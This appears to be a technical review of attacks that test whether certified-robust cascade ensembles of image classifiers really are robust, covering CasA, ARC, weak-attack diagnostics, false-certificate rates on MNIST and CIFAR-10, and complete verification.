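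The margin can be a poor proxy for the certificate because certifiers do not all fail at the same margin. Under the Lipschitz test of Leino and colleagues, for example, a model whose logits change very slowly with the input can certify an input with a small margin, while a model whose logits change quickly can fail to certify one with a large margin. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes none of its labels or certificates but makes the probabilities in the surrogate far more extreme.

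For the dual-network certifier, the result also depends on how loose the convex approximation is at that point. The certifier may reject an input with a large margin because many ReLU units could be either active or inactive within the ball. In a cascade, such a rejection can create a violation because it lets a later model supply the answer. An attacker who tries only to shrink the margin would not be searching for these inputs.

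The uniform distribution is also a stricter target than necessary, because a certificate must fail whenever the top two classes tie, regardless of the other classes' probabilities. Suppose a ten-class model gives two classes a probability of 0.4996 each and the other eight 0.0001 each. The point lies on a decision boundary, so no sound certifier can accept it, but its cross-entropy with the uniform distribution is about 7.5. An output with probability 0.9 for one class and 0.011 for each of the others has a cross-entropy of only about 4.1. Minimizing the surrogate therefore favors the second output, although its clear winner makes a certificate much more likely.

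Adding the terms together causes another problem. The surrogate rewards flattening one model's output further than necessary, and this gain may outweigh the penalty from another model that still accepts. The exact objective gives no such reward because each certifier contributes at most one point. The last model's loss also has no upper limit, so an attacker can drive it very high at a point where an earlier model accepts and returns y, which leaves the cascade's label unchanged.

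### Three runs on the number line

The cascade of F₁ and F₂ on the number line, with ε = 1, illustrates the procedure. F₁ accepts blue points from 0.5 upwards, and F₂ accepts red points below 1. PGD needs a differentiable function, so at a point t, let F₁'s lead for blue be t + 0.5 and F₂'s lead for red be 2 − t.

At t = 0 the cascade returns certified red. F₁ predicts blue, so it is the first target, and no earlier model has to fail. F₁'s lead for blue grows with t, so the search moves right in steps of 0.2. F₁ still rejects at 0.2 and 0.4. At the third step, t = 0.6, F₁ accepts and the cascade returns blue, which proves that the certificate at 0 is false.

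Algorithm 3.1, as published, checks the cascade's label only after the search has finished. Here PGD would continue to t = 1, the edge of the ball, where the cascade still returns blue. On an image, however, a search can pass through a violating point and leave it again, so the final check misses it. Checking every intermediate point avoids this but requires running the certifiers at each step.

At t = 1.2 the cascade returns certified blue from F₁, and F₂, the last model, is the only target. The attacker has to make F₁ reject and F₂ output red. Both surrogate terms improve as t decreases, so the search moves left through 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4. There F₁ rejects and F₂ returns red, so the certificate at 1.2 is false too.

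From t = 1.7, the same search moves left but must stop at 0.7, where F₁ still accepts. The attack fails, correctly in this case, because F₁ accepts every point in the ball. Only the search distinguishes this true certificate from the false one at 1.2.

### Published settings and the cost of the exact objective

Mangal and colleagues use 100 PGD steps in every experiment. The last column of the table below, derived from their settings, gives the longest distance that 100 steps can cover if each step has the listed size in the stated norm.

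| Dataset and norm | Radius | Step size | Length of 100 steps, in radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.004 | 4.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.012 | 4.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.58 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 0.0003 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.00124 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 36/255 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |

The last row is suspicious because, if each step has an ℓ2 length of 0.0003, a search that starts at x can cover only a fifth of the radius. The steps may have been longer, since the paper names stochastic gradient descent as the optimiser but doesn't say how it scales the gradient. The released code should show the actual step length. Until someone checks it, the low violation rates for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, all below 4%, are weak evidence that those cascades are nearly sound.

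The CIFAR-10 networks also rescale their inputs by subtracting a mean from the pixel values and dividing by 0.225. An attack that runs on the rescaled inputs must divide both the radius and the step size by 0.225, as Mangal and colleagues do. A tester who forgets to divide the radius searches less than a quarter of the intended radius.

To see how much the surrogates reduced accuracy, the researchers ran both versions of the attack on two cascades of small networks, in batches of 32 images on one graphics card. A lower ERA means a stronger attack.

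| Dataset and radius as printed | Objective | Claimed CRA | ERA | Minutes per batch | Memory per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Exact (dual networks) | 65.41% | 4.93% | 4.34 | 12,565 MB |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Surrogate | 65.41% | 7.67% | 0.06 | 4,548 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Exact (dual networks) | 28.32% | 23.79% | 2.43 | 10,124 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Surrogate | 28.32% | 22.92% | 0.06 | 4,898 MB |

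On MNIST the surrogate attack was about 70 times as fast as the exact attack. At these speeds, the full test set of 10,000 images would take about 19 minutes with the surrogates and almost 23 hours with the exact objective. But the surrogate attack missed adversarial inputs for at least 2.7% of the test images, since the exact attack succeeded on that many more. Mangal and colleagues used the surrogates for their main results, so their reported violation rates are lower bounds. The exact objective also gives only a lower bound, because PGD can fail to find adversarial inputs that exist.

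The CIFAR-10 rows seem to contain errors. The printed radius is 2/255, but the CRA of 28.32% matches the small cascade at 8/255 in the main results, where its CRA at 2/255 is 56.65%. The main results also list 23.79% as the ERA under the surrogate attack, while the comparison lists it under the exact attack. The two ERA values may be swapped. If so, the exact objective was stronger on CIFAR-10 too, by 0.87 percentage points.

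The model counts are also inconsistent. The comparison lists seven models for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10, but an appendix gives those counts for the cascades at the smaller radius and three models for each cascade at the larger radius. The time and memory figures may therefore belong to different cascades than the accuracy figures. A tester choosing between the objectives can run both on a few hundred inputs instead of relying on this comparison.

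### Why PGD can miss adversarial inputs that exist

Work on randomized ensembles shows how much a standard attack can overstate robustness. A randomized ensemble picks one of its models at random for each prediction, with fixed probabilities, and its robust accuracy is the average over that choice. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proposed a two-model version called boosted adversarial training (BAT). The first model learns from adversarial examples against itself, as in standard adversarial training, and the second learns from adversarial examples against the first. These ensembles come with empirical measurements of robustness but no certificates, so a successful attack shows only that the measured robustness was too high.

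The obvious attack on such an ensemble is to apply PGD to the average loss of its models, which the attacker can compute exactly because there are only a few models. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, call this adaptive PGD and prove that it can miss adversarial inputs even when all the models are linear.

The proof uses two linear classifiers with opposite slopes. On the number line, one model scores t + 1 and the other scores 1 − t, with a positive score meaning the correct label. Both are correct at t = 0. With a radius of 2, the attacker can fool one model by moving left past −1 or the other by moving right past 1, and either move halves the average accuracy. At t = 0 the two gradients are equal and opposite, so their average is zero and PGD never moves. A random starting point would break this exact balance, so the example proves that PGD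 is not guaranteed to succeed but does not explain its failures in practice.

Dbouk and Shanbhag draw a more realistic case in the plane, and a numerical version shows why a random start does not solve it. Let the input be a point (u, v), and let the two models have scores 1 − u and 1 − v. Both are correct at the origin. If the attacker can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.2, moving to (1.2, 0) fools the first model and moving to (0, 1.2) fools the second. Fooling both requires moving more than 1.41. PGD on the average loss moves along the diagonal and ends at about (0.85, 0.85), which fools neither model.

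PGD has found the true maximum of its objective, since the average cross-entropy is about 0.62 at the diagonal point and 0.56 at (1.2, 0). The objective favours bringing both models close to an error over causing one. More steps or more starting points would only lead back to the diagonal point, where neither model makes an error.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with a BAT ensemble of two ResNet-20 networks, adaptive PGD reduced robust accuracy to 61.10% in the ℓ∞ norm. Robust accuracy was higher with a random start (62.80%) and with ten restarts (62.95%). The restarts selected perturbations with a higher average loss, but these fooled the ensemble slightly less often.

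Fooling any one model in a randomized ensemble already helps the attacker, whereas a violation in a cascade requires all the relevant certifiers to give the result the attacker needs at the same point. Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorems therefore do not apply directly to CasA. But CasA's surrogates also add up losses from several models, so their maximum may likewise be a point that meets most of the conditions for a violation without being one.

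### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC ("attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), starts with a perturbation δ of zero and updates it using one model at a time. For each model, the attacker computes the direction g that leads most directly to the model's decision boundary, adds a multiple of g to δ, and rescales the result to length ε. The attacker keeps the new δ if it doesn't raise the ensemble's average accuracy, and otherwise returns to the previous one.

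The multiple, β, has to be large enough to fool the current model whatever the existing δ is. For a linear model with score w·x + b, a correct label y of 1 or −1 and a distance ζ < ε from x to the boundary, ARC uses

β = ε/(ε − ζ) · |y(w·δ)/‖w‖ + ζ| + ρ,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w if ε limits the ℓ2 norm, and ρ is a small positive number, set to 0.05ε. A model whose boundary lies close to the edge of the ball makes ε − ζ small and β large, so the new direction almost replaces the old perturbation.

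In the two-dimensional example, ARC first moves to (1.2, 0), which fools the first model and lowers the average accuracy from 1 to 0.5. For the second model, β is 6.06 and the candidate is about (0.23, 1.18). This candidate fools the second model but no longer the first, so the accuracy remains 0.5 and ARC keeps the candidate. No perturbation of this size lowers the accuracy below 0.5.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear models with two classes. This means that if all the models are correct at x and some allowed perturbation lowers their average accuracy, ARC finds one that does. It may not find the best one. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) shows that finding the optimal attack is NP-hard in general, even for linear models, once the number of models grows with the input dimension. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier,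 Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for the same difficulty: fooling as many linear models as possible with one perturbation is equivalent to fitting a linear classifier with as few errors as possible, which is known to be NP-hard.

Neural networks are not linear, so ARC approximates each one by a linear function at the current point, estimates which rival class has the nearest boundary, and takes a limited step. It repeats the pass over all the models many times and projects back into the ball when necessary. The proof of consistency no longer applies, but the measured differences are large. The table gives robust accuracies for BAT ensembles in the ℓ∞ norm and the accuracy of a single adversarially trained network under ordinary PGD. The radius is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

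| Dataset | Single model, PGD | Randomized ensemble, adaptive PGD | Randomized ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The ensembles look 11 to 15 points better than a single model under adaptive PGD, but they are worse under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same reversal for all five network architectures they tested on CIFAR-10, in both norms. They also built a randomized ensemble from three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes the models' weaknesses differ. Its robust accuracy fell from 43.36% under adaptive PGD to 14.88% under ARC.

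Some of the gap on BAT ensembles may arise because the adaptive PGD that Dbouk and Shanbhag analyse averages the models' losses. Pinot and colleagues noted in 2020 that averaging the logits instead makes the attack more efficient. Dbouk and Shanbhag's follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), reports that another group independently broke BAT with a version of PGD that averages the models' softmax outputs.

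The follow-up also explains why BAT was a bad design. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of data on which an attacker can fool each of two models. Randomizing between them beats using the better one if and only if, on more than |η₁ − η₂| of the data, the attacker can fool either model but never both with one perturbation. In a BAT ensemble η₂ is 1, because an attacker can fool the second model on every input. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, η₁ is at least 54%, the share on which PGD succeeds or the network is wrong from the start. If η₁ is exactly 54%, randomizing helps only if no single perturbation fools both models on at least 84% of the inputs where the first is vulnerable. That is unlikely, because adversarial perturbations often transfer from one model to another.

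The choice of attack matters less for better-balanced ensembles. In the follow-up, Dbouk and Shanbhag test nine CIFAR-10 ensembles that choose each model with equal probability, and they change ARC to visit the models in random order. Robust accuracy under the new version, ARC-R, is 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than under ARC and 2 to 4 points lower than under adaptive PGD. The 20-point gap for BAT therefore can't be used to estimate how much a standard attack misses on another ensemble.

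### Signs of a weak attack

A tester who finds no violations needs to know whether the attack could have found any. One check is to remove the limit on perturbation size. Every attack should then succeed, because the attacker can turn the image into one with a different label. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which examines machine learning in vote counting, reports that the momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD, failed this check. It left one ResNet-20 with 16% robust accuracy even though it could change every pixel over its full range.

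For a cascade, the tester should enlarge only the search region and leave the certifiers at radius ε. The search then has to target every model, including those missing from CasA's list, because a model that agrees with the cascade at x may accept a point more than ε from x with a different label.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists two comparisons that reveal misleading gradients. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one step, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not. If random search inside the ball finds more violations than PGD, the fault lies in the gradients or the surrogate objective. The restarts of Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest also comparing the loss with the number of successes. If a higher loss does not bring more successes, the tester should change the objective before using more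 computing time.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how several of these checks work together. The defence they attack adds noise to several copies of the image at different resolutions, and makes separate predictions from several layers of one network. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and uses the third-highest remaining score for each class. The defence's designers claimed empirical robustness, partly based on results from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

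Zhang and colleagues first tested the original evaluation using a method that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed. They replaced the network's final layer and retrained it so that every input was guaranteed to have a nearby adversarial example. A competent attack should then succeed every time, but the original code succeeded on only 60% of the inputs. A tester can check an attack on a certified ensemble the same way by building a cascade with known violations, as on the number line, and counting how many the attack finds.

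They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked this simpler model, and tried the resulting images on the original defence. The table gives the results on 100 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. From the third row on, each attack adds something to the previous one.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on the model without CrossMax | 32.6% |
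| Averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The large drop in the third row means that CrossMax had mainly made the adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find instead of removing them. CasA's surrogates use the same approach, replacing a combination rule that PGD cannot differentiate with one it can. In both cases the attacker has to test the final image on the real ensemble.

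AutoAttack is not always this weak. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes randomized ensembles of diverse models that resist ordinary PGD but not AutoAttack. A result from one standard tool is therefore weak evidence about an unusual ensemble. A tester can instead run several attacks and count an input as fragile if any of them succeeds. Zhang and colleagues combined two adaptive attacks this way and lowered the robust accuracy from 11.3% to 10.9%. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds such combinations systematically from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful change instead of searching a ball of fixed size. It compares them with AutoAttack at different budgets of model queries. Neither work deals with certificates, but minimum-norm attacks would suit a cascade because the size of the smallest successful change shows how far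 inside the certified radius the guarantee fails.

An attack can also appear stronger than it is. An earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the defence's limit. The code ran several attack stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image. Stanislav Fort, who co-designed the defence, found the mistake. In the corrected version, one script saves the adversarial images to disk, and a second script, which shares no code with the attack, loads and tests them against the original defence and data.

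The same separation is essential for a claim that a certificate is false, because the claim may rest on a single counterexample. The second script should measure the counterexample's distance from the original input in the stated norm, confirm that all pixel values are valid, and run the complete cascade at both points. If the attack works with continuous pixel values but saves 8-bit images, rounding can move a pixel by up to half a grey level. At a radius of 2/255, that is a quarter of the allowed change, enough to push the image out of the ball or undo the violation.

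## Measuring how often certificates are violated

A single verified counterexample shows that a cascade is unsound, but not how often its certificates are false. To measure this, Mangal and colleagues ran CasA on 15 of the cascades that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018. Depending on the cascade, the attack succeeded on between 2.7% and 88.9% of the test images that the cascade classified correctly and certified.

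### The test protocol

1. Fix the claim under test: the radius, the norm, the order of the models, and the label that the ensemble returns when no model accepts.
2. Run the complete ensemble on randomly chosen test inputs. Keep every input that it classifies correctly and certifies, and record which model issued the certificate.
3. Attack each of these inputs within ε.
4. Recheck every hit on the complete ensemble, using the real certifiers, the original pixel units and the valid pixel range.
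5. Repeat the whole procedure on a single sound model.

Inputs where all models agree and the last one accepts need no attack, but they still belong in the denominator of the violation rate, because leaving them out would inflate the rate.

Rechecking the 2018 cascades with the real certifiers means computing the exact dual bound. Wong and colleagues trained most of their networks with random projections, which only estimate the bound, and a certifier that uses the estimate can accept an input that the exact bound would reject. They note that one can compute the exact bound at test time.

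The distance between x and x′ has to be measured in the original pixel units. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a radius of 2/255 becomes about 0.035 after rescaling, so a tester who compares a distance in original units with 0.035 would accept changes more than four times too large. Searching at a radius slightly below ε, such as 0.999ε, keeps rounding errors from moving a counterexample outside the ε-ball.

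The pixels of x′ must also lie between 0 and 1. Most of an MNIST image is black background with value 0, so an attack that limits only the size of the change can easily produce negative pixels. CasA as published limits only the size, and clipping is not among the listed settings. A point with negative pixels would still refute soundness as Mangal and colleagues define it, because their definition covers all real vectors, but it would not be an image.

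In step 5, CasA reduces to ordinary PGD because the only model is also the last one. Any hit that survives the recheck contradicts a proven certificate, so it indicates a bug in the attack, the recheck or the certifier. A cascade made of copies of the same model is a useful second control because it also tests the code that combines the models. Neither control shows that the attack is strong, which requires a cascade with known violations.

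Mangal and colleagues report no such control. They left out the ERA of the single models because soundness already implies that it is at least as high as the CRA. They also excluded the released ℓ∞ ResNet cascades for CIFAR-10 because each contained only one model, although this would have made them suitable controls.

### The false-certificate rate and its denominator

The false-certificate rate f is the number of verified hits divided by the number of inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and certifies. Mangal and colleagues define it in their text as the percentage of test inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example, but in the caption of their results table they count only inputs that the cascade certifies and classifies correctly.

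Their numbers show which definition they used. Let A be the cascade's accuracy and C its CRA. Then

ERA = A − fC − u,

where u is the share of test inputs that the cascade classifies correctly but does not certify, and on which the attack succeeds. With the caption's denominator, A − fC agrees with the printed ERA to within 0.02 percentage points in ten of the 15 rows, so u is close to zero there. If f were a share of all test inputs, the corresponding difference A − f in the first row would be 7.91%, while the printed ERA is 11.17%.

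Computing the ERA takes more attacks than computing f, because the tester must also attack the correctly classified inputs that have no certificate.

Both measures leave out certificates on misclassified inputs, which can also be false. This omission matters most when accuracy is low. The large CIFAR-10 cascade at 8/255 classifies only 20.83% of the test images correctly, and Mangal and colleagues do not report how many of the misclassified images it certifies. CasA needs no true labels, so a tester can attack misclassified inputs too and report a second rate over all certified inputs.

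### Results for the 2018 cascades

In the table below, "single" means the best model in each cascade, and "exact" marks networks that Wong and colleagues trained without random projections.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Network | Single CRA | Single accuracy | Cascade CRA (claimed) | False-certificate rate | Cascade accuracy | Cascade ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small, exact | 95.54% | 98.96% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 96.62% | 11.17% |
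| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small | 94.94% | 98.79% | 96.07% | 81.93% | 96.24% | 17.51% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Large | 95.55% | 98.81% | 96.27% | 86.37% | 96.42% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Small | 56.21% | 85.23% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 65.80% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Large | 58.02% | 88.84% | 65.50% | 85.27% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Small | 46.43% | 60.86% | 56.65% | 11.51% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
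| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Large | 52.65% | 67.70% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 65.13% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Small | 20.58% | 27.60% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Large | 16.04% | 19.01% | 20.83% | 17.67% | 20.83% | 17.15% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Small, exact | 43.52% | 88.14% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 80.43% | 43.46% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Small | 43.34% | 87.73% | 74.66% | 40.93% | 79.07% | 45.73% |
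| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Large | 43.96% | 88.39% | 74.50% | 51.95% | 74.99% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Small | 46.05% | 54.39% | 49.89% | 3.61% | 51.37% | 49.27% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Large | 50.26% | 60.14% | 58.72% | 2.70% | 58.76% | 57.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | ResNet | 51.65% | 60.70% | 58.65% | 3.41% | 58.69% | 56.68% |

The attack found false certificates in every cascade. On MNIST, it succeeded on 81.93–88.87% of the correctly classified and certified images in the ℓ∞ norm and 40.93–51.95% in the ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 10.47–17.67% in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.70–3.61% in the ℓ2 norm.

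In the first row, the cascade classifies 9,633 of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly with a certificate. The attack breaks 88.71% of these, or about 8,545 images, so about 85.5% of the whole test set carries a false certificate. At most 1,088 images, or 10.9%, are certified, correct and unbroken. Adding the 29 images that are correct but uncertified gives 1,117, which is the printed ERA of 11.17%. The abstract contains both an accuracy of 11% under attack and a claim of certified accuracy on 97% of the test set, but the 97% matches this cascade's ordinary accuracy of 96.62%, since its CRA of 96.33% rounds to 96%.

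Most of these false certificates replaced true ones. The best single model certifies 95.54% of the test images with the correct label, and the cascade falsely certifies about 85.5% of them, so at least 80% of the test images must be in both groups. The single model would have provided a valid guarantee for all of those images. The cascade's nominal gain in CRA over the single model is 0.79 percentage points.

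In the ℓ2 rows for MNIST, the ERA is lower than accuracy minus false certificates, so the attack also succeeded on images without a certificate.

| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Correct but uncertified | Accuracy minus false certificates | Printed ERA | Difference (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, exact | 4.85% | 46.63% | 43.46% | 3.17% |
| Small | 4.41% | 48.51% | 45.73% | 2.78% |
| Large | 0.49% | 36.29% | 35.81% | 0.48% |

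In the two small cascades, the attack broke nearly two thirds of the correctly classified but uncertified images, and in the large one it broke almost all of them. These images lower the ERA but have no certificate to violate. Subtracting the ERA from the accuracy would therefore overestimate the number of false certificates. Two CIFAR-10 rows show the same effect on a smaller scale, with differences of 0.2 and 0.3 points.

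### Comparison with the best single model

In Mangal and colleagues' table, the cascade's ERA is lower than the CRA of its best single model in only seven of the 15 rows, although their introduction describes it as "almost always lower". All seven are on MNIST, and in one of them, the small exact cascade in the ℓ2 norm, the difference is 0.06 percentage points, or six images. In their results section, they write that the ERA is often significantly lower, which fits the MNIST results but not those for CIFAR-10.

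Where the claim holds, it proves that the cascade is less robust on this test set than its best member:

true robust accuracy of the cascade ≤ its ERA < CRA of the single model ≤ true robust accuracy of the single model.

In the other eight rows, the cascade's ERA is 1.1 to 6.9 points higher than the single model's CRA. This does not show that the cascade is more robust, because the ERA is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the CRA is a lower bound. For the large CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the cascade's robust accuracy is at most 58.15%. The single model's is between its CRA of 52.65% and its accuracy of 67.70%, so either could be more robust. A fair comparison would attack both with similar effort, or compare the single model's CRA with a CRA computed from a valid certificate for the cascade.

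### Why the rates differ so much between datasets

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on training order. In an appendix to the published version of their paper, Mangal and colleagues replaced the sequential training of the 2018 cascades with independent training. They trained three networks on the full training set that differed only in random initialisation and the randomness of training. They kept the same architecture, training code and certifier, and ran CasA on the resulting cascades.

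| Dataset, norm and radius | Network | Rate, trained in sequence | Rate, trained independently | CRA, independent | ERA, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small, exact | 88.71% | 0.32% | 97.07% | 98.10% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small | 81.93% | 0.27% | 96.25% | 97.40% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Small | 88.87% | 3.60% | 66.09% | 72.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Small | 11.51% | 6.43% | 55.53% | 54.59% |
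| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Small | 16.00% | 9.05% | 25.30% | 23.35% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Small, exact | 44.72% | 0.0002% (as printed) | 47.42% | 73.56% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Small | 40.93% | 0.00% | 47.40% | 72.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Small | 3.61% | 3.29% | 52.33% | 53.71% |

The printed rate of 0.0002% is impossible, because one violation among the 4,742 correctly classified and certified images would be 0.02%. The figure is probably a fraction rather than a percentage, which would mean one violation.

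Independent training nearly removed the violations that CasA could find on MNIST but had much less effect on CIFAR-10, which has the highest rates among the independently trained cascades. The dataset alone therefore does not explain the high MNIST rates under sequential training. The number of models does not explain them either. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, the small cascade has three models under both training methods, but its rate is 88.87% with sequential training and 3.60% with independent training. Among the sequentially trained cascades, the large one for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm has six models and the lowest rate.

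These results also partly make up for the missing control. If the attack had searched too large a ball on MNIST, it would probably have found many violations in the independently trained cascades too.

Mangal and colleagues suggest that sequential training makes the later models degenerate: very robust but inaccurate, like a function that returns the same label for almost every input. If so, an attacker only has to make the earlier models reject, and a later model will return a wrong label. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

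Two patterns in their results fit the hypothesis. First, accuracy equals the CRA in four of the 15 cascades, so every correct prediction has a certificate, as would happen if the last model accepted every input. Second, only 7.67% to 17.51% of MNIST images survive in the ℓ∞ norm. If the last model always returned the same digit, an attacker could not use it to break images of that digit, and each digit makes up roughly a tenth of the test set. The match may be a coincidence. Sorting the surviving images by digit would show whether most belong to one class.

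Degenerate models cannot fully explain the violation rates, because three of the four cascades whose accuracy equals their CRA are for CIFAR-10, where the rates are below 18%. A violation also requires the earlier models to reject some input in the ball, and on CIFAR-10 they may accept every input in it, possibly because the ball is smaller. In the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can change an MNIST pixel by about 25 or 76 grey levels, compared with 2 or 8 on CIFAR-10.

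The ℓ2 radii differ too. Wong and colleagues chose them so that the ℓ2 ball would have about the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball, using the conversion

ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞,

where d is the number of input values. An MNIST image has 784 values, which gives 1.58 for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 should give about 63/255. The published 36/255 corresponds to 1,024 values, the number in one colour channel. The CIFAR-10 attacks in the ℓ2 norm therefore had less room than the conversion implies, in addition to the suspiciously short steps in the published settings.

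Nobody has separated these explanations for CIFAR-10. A large radius alone cannot be enough to cause frequent violations, since the independently trained MNIST cascades have the same radii as the sequentially trained ones but very few known violations. For each failed attack, a tester could record which models' certifiers still accept the final point. If the first model's certifier usually does, the attack is failing to make it reject, and running the exact certifier over the ball would show whether rejection is possible anywhere in it.

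The experiment also shows why a tester should count violated certificates instead of only comparing the ERA with the CRA. In six of the eight independently trained cascades, the ERA is higher than the CRA, as expected for a sound model, but CasA found false certificates in five of those six. These false certificates don't bring the ERA below the CRA because a larger number of correctly classified but uncertified images survive the attack and raise the ERA.

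### Confidence bounds and what they cover

A measured rate has two sources of error, sampling and missed violations. Another random set of test inputs would give a slightly different rate, but this error is small for the first row of the main table. With 9,633 images and a rate of 88.71%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 percentage points either way. The attack may also miss violations, which would make the measured rate too low for the inputs tested. It cannot be too high for those inputs, because the recheck removes false hits.

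The distinction matters most when the attack finds no violations. Suppose the attack would succeed on a share p of all correctly classified, certified inputs from the same distribution. The probability that it fails on all n randomly sampled inputs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound, which is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 inputs.

This bound applies only to violations that this attack can find. An attack that always returned x unchanged would also find no violations in 1,000 inputs and get the same bound of 0.3%. If the attack succeeds on only a third of the inputs that have violations, the result is compatible with a true rate of 0.9%. A tester can measure the attack's success rate on a cascade with planted violations, but the rate may be different for the ensemble under test.

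For the independently trained MNIST cascades in the ℓ2 norm, zero hits among 4,740 images give an upper bound of 0.06% on the first cascade's violation rate, and one hit among 4,742 gives 0.10% for the second. If that hit is genuine, the second cascade is still unsound.

The sample size in these formulas is the number of correct and certified inputs, which can be much smaller than the number of test images. For the large CIFAR-10 cascade at 8/255, a tester needs about 4,800 test images to obtain 1,000 such inputs. The inputs must also be a random sample. Taking the first 1,000 images of a sorted test set, or only those with large margins, would invalidate the bound.

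Missed violations are a realistic concern for ensembles, and not only for the randomized ones that Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found that evaluations with the leading attacks of the time considerably overestimated the robustness of ensembles trained to make attacks transfer less between their models.

### What complete verification could add

If it finishes, a complete verifier either finds a violation or proves that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found more adversarial examples with such a verifier than with a strong gradient-based attack, and certified more samples than earlier methods.

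Mixed-integer programming replaces the triangle in the dual-network method with an exact description of each ReLU unit. If the unit's input ẑ lies between a negative bound ℓ and a positive bound u, one can introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and require

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ ua and z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a).

The constraints force z = ẑ when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. The solver has to search over combinations of values for these variables, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units.

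Results for small networks show how much uncertainty this can remove. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) lists several bounds on the robust error of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST with the dual-network method. At radius 0.1, the bounds range from 13.39% to 18.32%, and two of the tighter ones both equal 14.45%.

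A cascade is harder to verify than a single network because its label at x′ depends on the certifiers' results there. The dual bound contains the ratios u/(u − ℓ), which change with x′ in a way that linear constraints cannot express exactly. Two simpler queries, derived from soundness and the lemma on accepting models, would still give an answer for some inputs.

If all models agree at x and the last model's label is constant across the ball, the cascade's label cannot change, so the certificate is true. A complete verifier can prove that the last model's label is constant even for some inputs that the model's own certifier rejects.

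The second can prove a certificate false without running any certifier inside the search. The solver looks for a point x′ within ε of x that the last model labels differently from the cascade's label at x. For each earlier model, it also looks for a point within ε of x′ that the model labels differently from x′. If the solver finds all these points, no earlier model is robust at x′, so their sound certifiers must all reject there. The cascade then returns the last model's label, and the certificate at x is false. If the solver proves that no such set of points exists, the certificate may still be false, because an incomplete certifier can reject a point where its model is robust, and because an intermediate model can supply a label that differs from the cascade's label at x.

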